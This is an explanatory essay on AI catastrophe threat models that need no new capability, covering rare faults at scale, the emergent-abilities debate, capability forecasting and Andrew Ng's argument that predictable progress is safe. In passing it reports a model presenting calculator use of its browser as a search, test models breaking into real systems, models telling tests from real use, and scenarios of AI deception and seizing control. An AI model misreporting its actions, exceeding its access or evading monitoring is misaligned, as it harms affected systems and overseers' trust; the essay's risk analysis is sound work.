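# How AI could cause a catastrophe without any new or unexpected capability

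## What these threat models are and how to recognise one

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe start from what AI systems can already do, or will be able to do if present trends continue. In these arguments, the harm comes from how people use those systems: billions of times a day, in place of paid workers, with many organisations relying on the same few models and fewer people checking the results. Many other arguments depend on a model gaining an ability that nobody predicted and people noticing too late.

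Such a harm can arise from a rare fault that testing misses. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If the underlying model had a fault that appeared once in every 2.5 million messages, the fault would occur about a thousand times a day. In a million realistic test messages, the expected number of faults would be 0.4, so a developer who ran that many before release would have a chance of e^(−0.4), or about 67%, of releasing the model without ever seeing the fault.

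Real testing has limits of roughly this size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model in place of the old one and searches the new replies for bad behaviour. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it relies on targeted tests and deliberate attacks on the model for those. At mid-2025 volumes, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI reports more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

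The model in this example does not become more capable. A thousand slightly wrong answers a day would be a nuisance, but more serious faults would add up in the same way. How much harm could AI cause through abilities that researchers have already measured or can forecast? Is such harm any less likely if AI improves smoothly, with fewer of the unforeseen jumps known as emergent abilities?

### Capability, propensity, access and deployment

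A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about, including the conditions each step needs. In computer security, a threat usually means an attacker. Some AI harms involve no attacker, so Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathways". But "threat model" is also commonly used in a broader sense. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses it for any systematic look at how AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve work, without having to prove that one will happen.

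A step in a threat model can depend on four facts about an AI system. Its capability is what it can do when someone sets it up to succeed. Its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Its access is the files, accounts, networks and machines it can reach. Its deployment is who uses it, how often, for what work and under what supervision.

What a model tends to do (its propensity) can easily differ from what it is able to do (its capability). OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action to the user as a search. Any chatbot with a browser is able to do that, so the discovery was about the model's propensity. The habit was also hard to forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a later model, GPT-5.4, but the rate in real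 use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. It was their worst forecast for that model, and most of the others were far closer.

A model can get access it was not meant to have even when no one has misjudged its skill. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The testers had set out to measure hacking ability, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

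Developers already separate some of these facts in their own documents. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview covers usage, capabilities and propensities separately. One fact about the model's deployment is that it did heavy work inside the company while only certain outside customers could use it. How long a model runs is another deployment fact. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that limited internal use revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring.

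Of the four, only capability is about what a model can do. The other three can change overnight while capability stays the same. For example, a firm might connect the model to its payment system, or a price cut might multiply the number of users. Capability and access do overlap, because a model with a browser can do things that the same model can't do without one. It makes sense to measure capability with the tools the model will have in use, and to treat the decision to provide those tools as part of access.

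### How much harm counts

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of societies or the permanent loss of human control. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Some laws use a much lower threshold.

Within that range, the important distinction is whether humanity can recover. Bales confines his argument to existential catastrophe, a term he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. A permanent collapse of civilisation also qualifies, as do permanent disempowerment by AI systems and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship in which people survive but can no longer change course. A pandemic that killed five million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild.

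Most documented harm from digital systems falls far short of either. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, by the figure Bales cites. The harm to the affected hospitals was severe, but they recovered. A threat model that ends with damage of this size does not yet describe a catastrophe. It needs further steps, supported by their own evidence.

### The membership test

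A known-capability pathway is a threat model in which no step needs an AI ability beyond those that tests have measured or that existing trends predict. To check whether a threat model qualifies, an analyst lists its steps and what each requires an AI system to do. The analyst first assumes that AI abilities stay at today's measured level while everything else can change, including prices, numbers of users, permissions, connections and human habits. If every step is still possible, the threat model qualifies in the strong form. If any step is not, the analyst repeats the check with abilities at the level that measured trends predict. A threat model that is possible only at that level qualifies on trend, and one that is still impossible depends on an ability that those trends don't predict.

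Someone who doubts the strong form has to show that a measurement is wrong, or that a human or physical step in the chain would fail, whereas someone who doubts the on-trend form can accept every step and still say that the trend will not continue. Bales calls the weaker kind of claim a conditional threat model, meaning a claim about how likely catastrophe is if certain assumptions about the future hold. His own model assumes, without arguing for it, that AI rapidly becomes more sophisticated and spreads through the economy, that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not become insatiable maximisers of some goal. Every on-trend pathway is conditional on at least the trend continuing. A strong-form pathway assumes nothing about future AI abilities, though it may well make other assumptions, such as that use keeps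 growing or that nobody repairs the fault.

The test does not measure how likely a harm is, and a harm that passes can still come as a surprise. The fault in the opening example uses only familiar abilities, but it could still surprise the developer because the model had an unknown propensity. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however extensive the testing beforehand.

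### Four cases

The first example is a model that suddenly acquires great strategic skill, hides it from its testers and uses it to seize control. This scenario fails both versions of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. No trend can predict a skill that appears suddenly and out of sight. Failing the test does not refute the scenario, but it does mean that the scenario depends on a surprise. A slower version might pass the test based on trends. The same report found that models were improving at working autonomously, and that it had become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use. If strategic skill grew along a line that researchers could measure, the scenario would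 become a known-capability pathway.

The threat model of a rare fault at huge volume passes in the strong form, because chatbots already have the abilities and the users it needs. The number of failures is the fault rate multiplied by the number of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, found a severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that comes to about 76,000 daily, though the study found visible harm at a lower rate. Whether the total could ever amount to a catastrophe depends on what a single fault can do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that one failure may be enough for the gravest behaviours. But a fault that grave still requires an ability the model has. A chatbot cannot leak dangerous instructions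 that it is unable to produce, however many people ask. Passing in the strong form therefore shows only that faults can add up at scale, and their severity has to be shown case by case.

In another scenario, AI replaces most human labour and people lose the influence that came with being needed, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. If AI abilities stayed at today's level, this would stall early, because no test has shown AI systems able to do most paid work, a great deal of which is physical. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ran to December 2025, found no effect on overall employment, though they did find signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. The scenario could happen without an unexpected capability only if AI abilities keep improving on trend for long enough and new jobs don't make up for the old ones. The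 economists they surveyed disagree about whether new jobs would do so, and that disagreement is as much about the economy as about AI.

Help with a biological attack is the hardest of the four to place, because the answer depends on measurements that keep changing. Chin describes the pathway in three stages: a model with the relevant knowledge, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. In February 2025 Bales judged the biological abilities of language models too rudimentary to raise the risk of proliferation by much. Later that year several developers added safeguards to new models, after their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices. For the membership test, such results neither establish the ability nor show that it is absent. The later stages are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much the difficulty of getting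 materials still holds attackers back. On that evidence the pathway passes on trend, but whether it meets the strong form remains open. Anyone applying the test has to repeat it for each new generation of models and each kind of attacker, because help that would greatly improve a novice's chances may add little to an expert's.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a technology can do great harm while working as intended is much older than AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought it into the field as "structural risk". At the time, people mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone means harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people using these categories look only at the last link in the causal chain. Their historical example was the railways of 1914, which worked as designed. On one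 prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped start a war that many of them saw as defensive.

They also gave a smaller example from AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the risk, because whoever replaces that person faces the same pressures.

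That essay covered AI risk in general and did not address how bad things could get with the AI of its day. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) did so in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor, a term they also borrow from Ord, makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's response to one, but is not itself such a catastrophe. The usual example is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already affects such factors by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by making information less secure. They mostly consider near-term AI, meaning systems that exist or have a clear path to being built, which is close to the split between measured and on-trend abilities. Their position paper shows that there are causal routes from AI to existential risk, but it does not estimate how much risk they add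 and deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits.

By 2026 the most official survey of AI risk, by Bengio and colleagues, included a version of the structural view. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Each class contains some risks that pass the membership test and some that fail it. Malfunctions, for example, include ordinary unreliability, which today's systems clearly show, and loss of control, which the survey judged to be beyond their capabilities. The survey's systemic class is also narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view. It covers labour markets and human autonomy, whereas their leading example was nuclear deterrence.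 If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, it could push a frightened government to strike first, even in a war without AI weapons.

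## How predictable AI capabilities have been

A threat model that passes the membership test only on the basis of a trend is no more reliable than the forecast behind it. Some forecasts about language models have been very good. As developers train larger models with more computing power, the models' loss falls along a smooth curve. (Loss is a penalty that shrinks as a model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next.) Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that researchers had traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a threat model depends on whether a system can do specific things, such as add up an invoice or break into a server, and forecasts of those abilities have been much less consistently accurate.

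### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large models suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Arithmetic was a leading example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The score of Google's LaMDA jumped only at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from law to history, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion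 did far better.

Flat results on another test, Word in Context, misled experts. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not beat chance. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and they suggested building a different kind of model. Google later beat chance just by making the same general kind of model bigger, with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

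Wei and colleagues thought the threshold for each ability could change. Better training data, for example, could let a smaller model gain the ability. They also noted that the way researchers scored a test might hide gradual improvement, and this became the main objection to their claim.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in test scores came from the scoring method. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and the examiner gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. An examiner who gives partial credit might instead count the wrong digits.

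| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The all-or-nothing score rises by less than three percentage points when p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but by 56 points when p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, a step less than half as large. The number of wrong digits falls steadily throughout the table, with no sudden change in the model.

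Schaeffer and colleagues express this as a general formula. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where a token is a small piece of text (here, one digit), c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The model then gets one token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), and L tokens in a row with probability exp(−L(N/c)^α). The longer the answer, the larger a model must be before its score rises much above zero. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false, but its curves closely resemble the published jumps.

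Small tests make the illusion worse. At p = 0.5, the model still gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of getting none completely right, so the ability looks absent. A test of 10,000 questions would find about ten correct answers. Researchers also had few models to compare. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query came in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so any steady improvement between those two sizes would look like a sudden jump.

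"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models' results on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. It kept the models' answers but replaced exact-match scoring with a count of the edits needed to correct each answer. Under the new scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring.

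Schaeffer and colleagues had only published results for most other models, so they used BIG-Bench, a public collection of tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of a jump. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact match, which works like the ten-digit example. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option as the most probable. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by how much probability the model had put on the right option, those jumps disappeared too. They added that some jumps could be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, or some 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at around a million), so a few would probably jump by chance.

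In their last experiments, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of sudden abilities in vision models, so they trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. Networks that read handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers counted only the sets in which every image was read correctly.

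These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the earlier jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues state in the paper that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which reported him as suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

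### The jumps that remained

Other scientists thought that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, Quanta Magazine reported. For one thing, explaining a jump afterwards is easier than forecasting it. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

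They had also called all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that small errors could spoil. Schaeffer's multiple-choice results answer part of this objection. Multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps, because a tiny shift in probability from one option to another can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

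The best evidence that some jumps are real came a year later. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. Among models with the same training data and architecture, those with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests, whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. This happened with continuous scores as well as all-or-nothing ones, so the scoring rule can't be the whole cause.

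At least one plausible mechanism could produce a real threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that models learn language in separate units of skill. A model would fail a task that needs several units until it had learned all of them. If the hypothesis is right, giving partial credit for the final answer might reveal little progress before the model learns the last unit.

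Thresholds in loss are still useful to forecasters. Developers can predict a planned model's loss quite well, so once one model has crossed a threshold, they can estimate which of their later models will also cross it. The first crossing is hard to predict because developers have no earlier model from which to locate the threshold.

Another objection is that although Schaeffer's arithmetic is correct, users often care only about the all-or-nothing result. Wei argued in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that a near miss deserves little credit. Similarly, a payment with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the right person, and an attack that almost works does not give the attacker access to the server. Partial credit is better for predicting an ability, but the all-or-nothing score is often a closer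 measure of its consequences.

A small error in predicting how often a model gets each digit right can become a large error in predicting how often it gets the whole answer right. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a future model will get each digit right with probability 0.95, and the true figure turns out to be 0.92. That forecast is very close, but it would lead the forecaster to expect the model to get 60% of ten-digit answers right, when it would actually get 43%.

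### Forecasting scores before a model exists

Developers have successfully forecast some AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, which the company registered before it had finished training the model. OpenAI based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and most of the predictions were close. However, it left out the 15 hardest problems and warned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

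A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen used weaker models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a group of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, compared with 18 for individual tasks. Some tasks come out better than expected and others worse, so the errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged.

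Later work also found that performance on single tasks is hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the whole pattern. Schaeffer and a larger group had already explained part of the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Predicting a multiple-choice score requires knowing both how much probability a model will give the right option and how it will spread the rest over the particular wrong options. The second is much harder to extrapolate.

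This research suggests that many individual abilities improve in ways nobody can yet forecast well, though they may be forecastable in principle. Owen's predictions for single tasks were still clearly better than chance, and better tests that give partial credit should make such predictions more accurate.

### Smooth progress, known dates and actual predictions

People often merge three claims when they call AI progress predictable: that progress is smooth on an index that averages many tests, that someone could have predicted when a particular ability would appear, and that forecasters actually did so. The first can easily be true when the other two are false, because an average can rise steadily while scores on individual tests jump at different times.

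Similarly, an ability that nobody predicted may still have been predictable, if some method could have forecast it from the information available at the time. Schaeffer's rescoring of GPT-3 is evidence of predictability, because it found signs of gradual improvement in the answers of small models. But nobody had used those signs to make a forecast. Learning later that a forecast was possible is little help to a government or company that did not expect the ability.

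Forecasters have made large errors. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reviews a 2021 project in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by the middle of 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. Google's Minerva, which achieved that score, had extra training on scientific and mathematical text, so the trend among general models would not have given the right answer either. But extra training on relevant text was not an unusual idea in 2021, so the error seems to reflect a failure by the forecasters and doesn't prove that the result was unpredictable.

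Forecasts of product releases can be wrong even when forecasters judge AI capabilities correctly, because a release date depends on a company's plans as much as on its technology. In August 2026, the forecaster FutureSearch estimated when Google would release its next leading model. Google made that model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available on October 13. FutureSearch had given a 10% chance that this would happen by a date five months later. Release dates may still be the dates that matter most for threat models that require many people to have access.

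### Google's steady index

The same model provides a test of the claim about smooth averages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had begun to automate parts of it. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

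To outside observers, the same release can look like a large jump or a small one, depending on which earlier models they compare it with. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs an index that combines many tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model scored 53. Google's last model outside its lighter Flash range had come out more than seven months earlier and scored 30, so anyone following only Google's larger models would have seen a rise of 23 points at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 41 in the meantime, which reduces the rise to 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 53, so the release did not raise the field's top score.

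Whether progress looks steady depends on whose models go into the average and how often they are released. Google's report supports the claim that one company's aggregate progress has been smooth. It is much weaker evidence about any single ability, since an index can follow its trend while one of its components improves much faster than the rest.

The causes of progress may also change while its rate stays steady. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His account seems to conflict with October's finding of no significant acceleration, but both could be true if AI's help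 was making up for progress that had become harder in other ways, or if most of the benefit came later. In either case, extrapolating from past scores would give little warning of an acceleration if AI's contribution keeps growing.

### A model seven months ahead of trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to reconcile with the view that dangerous abilities emerge predictably. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, though some critics thought the company was exaggerating.

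Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measured how well a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. Scores on the index had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

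Extrapolating that line would have put Mythos's level of skill around November 2026. The ability did not appear from nowhere in Wei's sense, because earlier models were already developing exploits and getting better at it. But the date would have been off by seven months, which is a large error for a trend little more than a year old.

No one could have used this index to predict the date either, because Epoch built it after the model was released. Much of Mythos's lead came from tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which appeared only after people had begun comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, and some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Abilities that improve quickly are often hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model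 capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the testing organisation METR, that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and its results resemble the ten-digit arithmetic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. If a model becomes slightly more reliable at each step, it can become much more likely to complete a long attack. That could explain the results, but Mythos may also have gained skills that only long attacks require.

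In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, while all other models failed every time. Ten attempts are very few, so this is weak evidence that the ability appeared suddenly. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. The average number of steps each model completed would be a better measure of whether the others were getting close. AISI had not given that figure for Mythos, so Epoch left the result out of its index.

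The evidence on finding weaknesses was much less clear. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations securing their software with Mythos, so the surge may partly reflect more searching. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch had no good test to separate the model's skill from the effort spent searching. Nobody can yet tell whether Mythos was ahead of trend at finding weaknesses, which was half of Anthropic's claim.

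Whether a new model breaks a trend also depends on what the trend is plotted against. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models bigger was effectively a break in itself. Google's explanation of Argon's high score is similar. Curves that relate ability to computing power can hold while forecasts by calendar date fail, because the date also depends on how much computing power a company decides to use. Scaling curves cannot predict that decision, which depends on budgets and competition.

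### How far the evidence goes

There is strong evidence that loss is predictable, and fairly strong evidence that broad averages are. Schaeffer and colleagues also made a good case that many of the most famous jumps in ability resulted from scoring methods and small samples. The evidence that single abilities are predictable is much weaker. Du's thresholds still appear under a different score, single-task forecasts have large errors, and the ability arrived earlier than expected in both the MATH forecasts and Epoch's analysis of Mythos. Those two cases probably make abilities look less predictable than they are, since people rarely investigate a model that performs as expected. But they still show that forecasters cannot reliably predict to within a few months when a dangerous ability will arrive.

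For on-trend pathways, the order of events is therefore usually more reliable than the dates. If a threat model depends on a skill that is a year away on current trends, an error as large as the forecasting error for Mythos would mean the skill arrives in five months.

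## The argument that predictable progress is safe

If AI abilities improve steadily, people seem likely to notice a dangerous one before it can do much harm. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, made this argument in a letter to its readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He relied on Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

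Ng expects AI to learn deception as gradually as children do, and he is sure that people would see it coming and have plenty of time to stop it. He gives the example of a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to send Ng to the wrong room, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard the plan. His other example is AlphaGo, a program whose victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public but followed many years of gradual improvement. Ng's confidence depends on developers continuing to monitor what their systems can do and to red-team them, which means attacking them in search of faults.

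Schaeffer's conclusion was more limited. He told Stanford HAI that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, might still have huge consequences, but that "we should be able to see it coming". Seeing it coming would give people warning, but they might not act on it.

The reassurance argument, as a whole, has four premises:

1. AI abilities grow smoothly.
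2. People can see the growth in time to act.
3. People stop the dangers they see.
4. The dangers that matter come from new abilities.

Schaeffer's experiments mainly test whether abilities grow smoothly. It is less certain that people can see the growth in time, because forecasters have badly misjudged when some individual abilities would arrive. Deception fits Ng's argument especially poorly, because he caught his children only because they were bad at it. A deceiver leaves fewer signs as it improves, so the warning is clearest while the skill is still too poor to be taken seriously. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could weaken the monitoring that Ng relies on.

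Governments and companies are the ones who must stop the dangers people foresee, so the best evidence of whether they will is how often they have prevented other disasters they foresaw. So far, AI policy has not closely followed AI ability. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings welcomes the change for now because it considers other AI risks more urgent.

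Ng's conclusion depends on the premise that the dangers that matter come from new abilities, though he does not say so outright. He proposes monitoring capabilities, but a developer could do that perfectly without learning how many hospitals had stopped checking a model's answers. Evidence about heavy use, shared models and delegated decisions therefore bears on this premise. For example, in 2026 Stanford HAI reported concerning patterns in how hiring algorithms already in use reject candidates, and the algorithms needed no new ability to produce those patterns. The harm is far short of a catastrophe, so the example shows only that old abilities can cause harm on a large scale.

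### What evidence against surprise does to the total risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much comfort smooth progress can give. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will gain dangerous abilities in surprise jumps, and a 4% risk of catastrophe if it does. Suppose that known-capability pathways add a further 3% whether or not any jumps occur. The total risk is then 0.5 × 4% + 3%, or 5%. (Simple addition ignores the small chance of both catastrophes happening. If the two were independent, the total would be 4.94%.)

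Now suppose that, after new research, everyone puts the chance of surprise jumps at only 10%. The total falls by almost a third, to 0.1 × 4% + 3%, or 3.4%, and Ng would be right to take some comfort from that. But the known-capability pathways still contribute 3%, and their share has risen from 60% to 88%. Ruling out surprise jumps completely would lower the total only to 3%.

The research does not directly affect the 3%, because no step in those pathways depends on a surprise. It could affect it indirectly by changing what its readers do. A government that expects AI to gain a skill within a year or two can pay for defences and write rules beforehand. A company that finds its models' progress predictable may come to trust them, give them more work and stop checking the results.

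| Invented case | Risk from surprise jumps | Risk from known-capability pathways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of jumps | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance of jumps | 0.4% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 10% chance, and preparation cuts the known risk by a third | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 10% chance, and wider use raises the known risk by half | 0.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

In the last row, wider use cancels nearly all of the benefit. It is easy to imagine rare faults increasing by half, because their number rises in proportion to use. This kind of trust would also rest on the wrong evidence, because a company may forecast a model's average score very well and still know little about a fault that appears once in a million conversations.

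A surprising advance may lead to more preparation than a predicted one. Anthropic offered a large amount in credits for securing software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of trend. A model that was on trend might have prompted a smaller effort.

The example also leaves out the possibility that a danger people no longer expect to arrive suddenly could still arrive more slowly, as a known-capability pathway. The fall from 50% to 10% removed 1.6 percentage points of risk. If half of that came back as a slower version of the same danger, the total risk would be 4.2% instead of 3.4%.

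### How gradual skill can have sudden effects

Smooth progress may give less warning than it seems to. People usually care about whether an AI system can outdo a particular rival, such as a chess player, a programmer or a bank's security team, and a system can improve at a constant rate for decades and then overtake that rival within a few years.

Chess is a popular example. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and a program rated d points above its opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. In the usual telling, programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later.

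The formula makes the change look less abrupt, because a program has to gain about 763 points to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year. The measured record was also fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although one in 2008 was worth four. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), also from AI Impacts, estimated that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best human players. Anyone who followed the ratings had decades of notice, so chess is at least as good evidence for Ng's view as for his critics'.

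Results change faster when the outcome depends on many games. A program rated 100 points below a champion would score 36% against them on average. If it gains 50 points a year, after four years it is 100 points ahead and would average 64%. Over a match of 25 games with no draws, its chance of winning would rise from 7% to 93%. The program improved at a steady rate, but the match goes to whoever wins more games, so a small advantage in each game makes winning the match much more likely.

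Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are a more recent example. Early agents made errors that led to further errors, and often did not save experienced programmers any time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was useful for some work. By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, many programmers were handing over large parts of their jobs. Opus 4.5 appears to have been a better version of the models before it, rather than a new kind of system.

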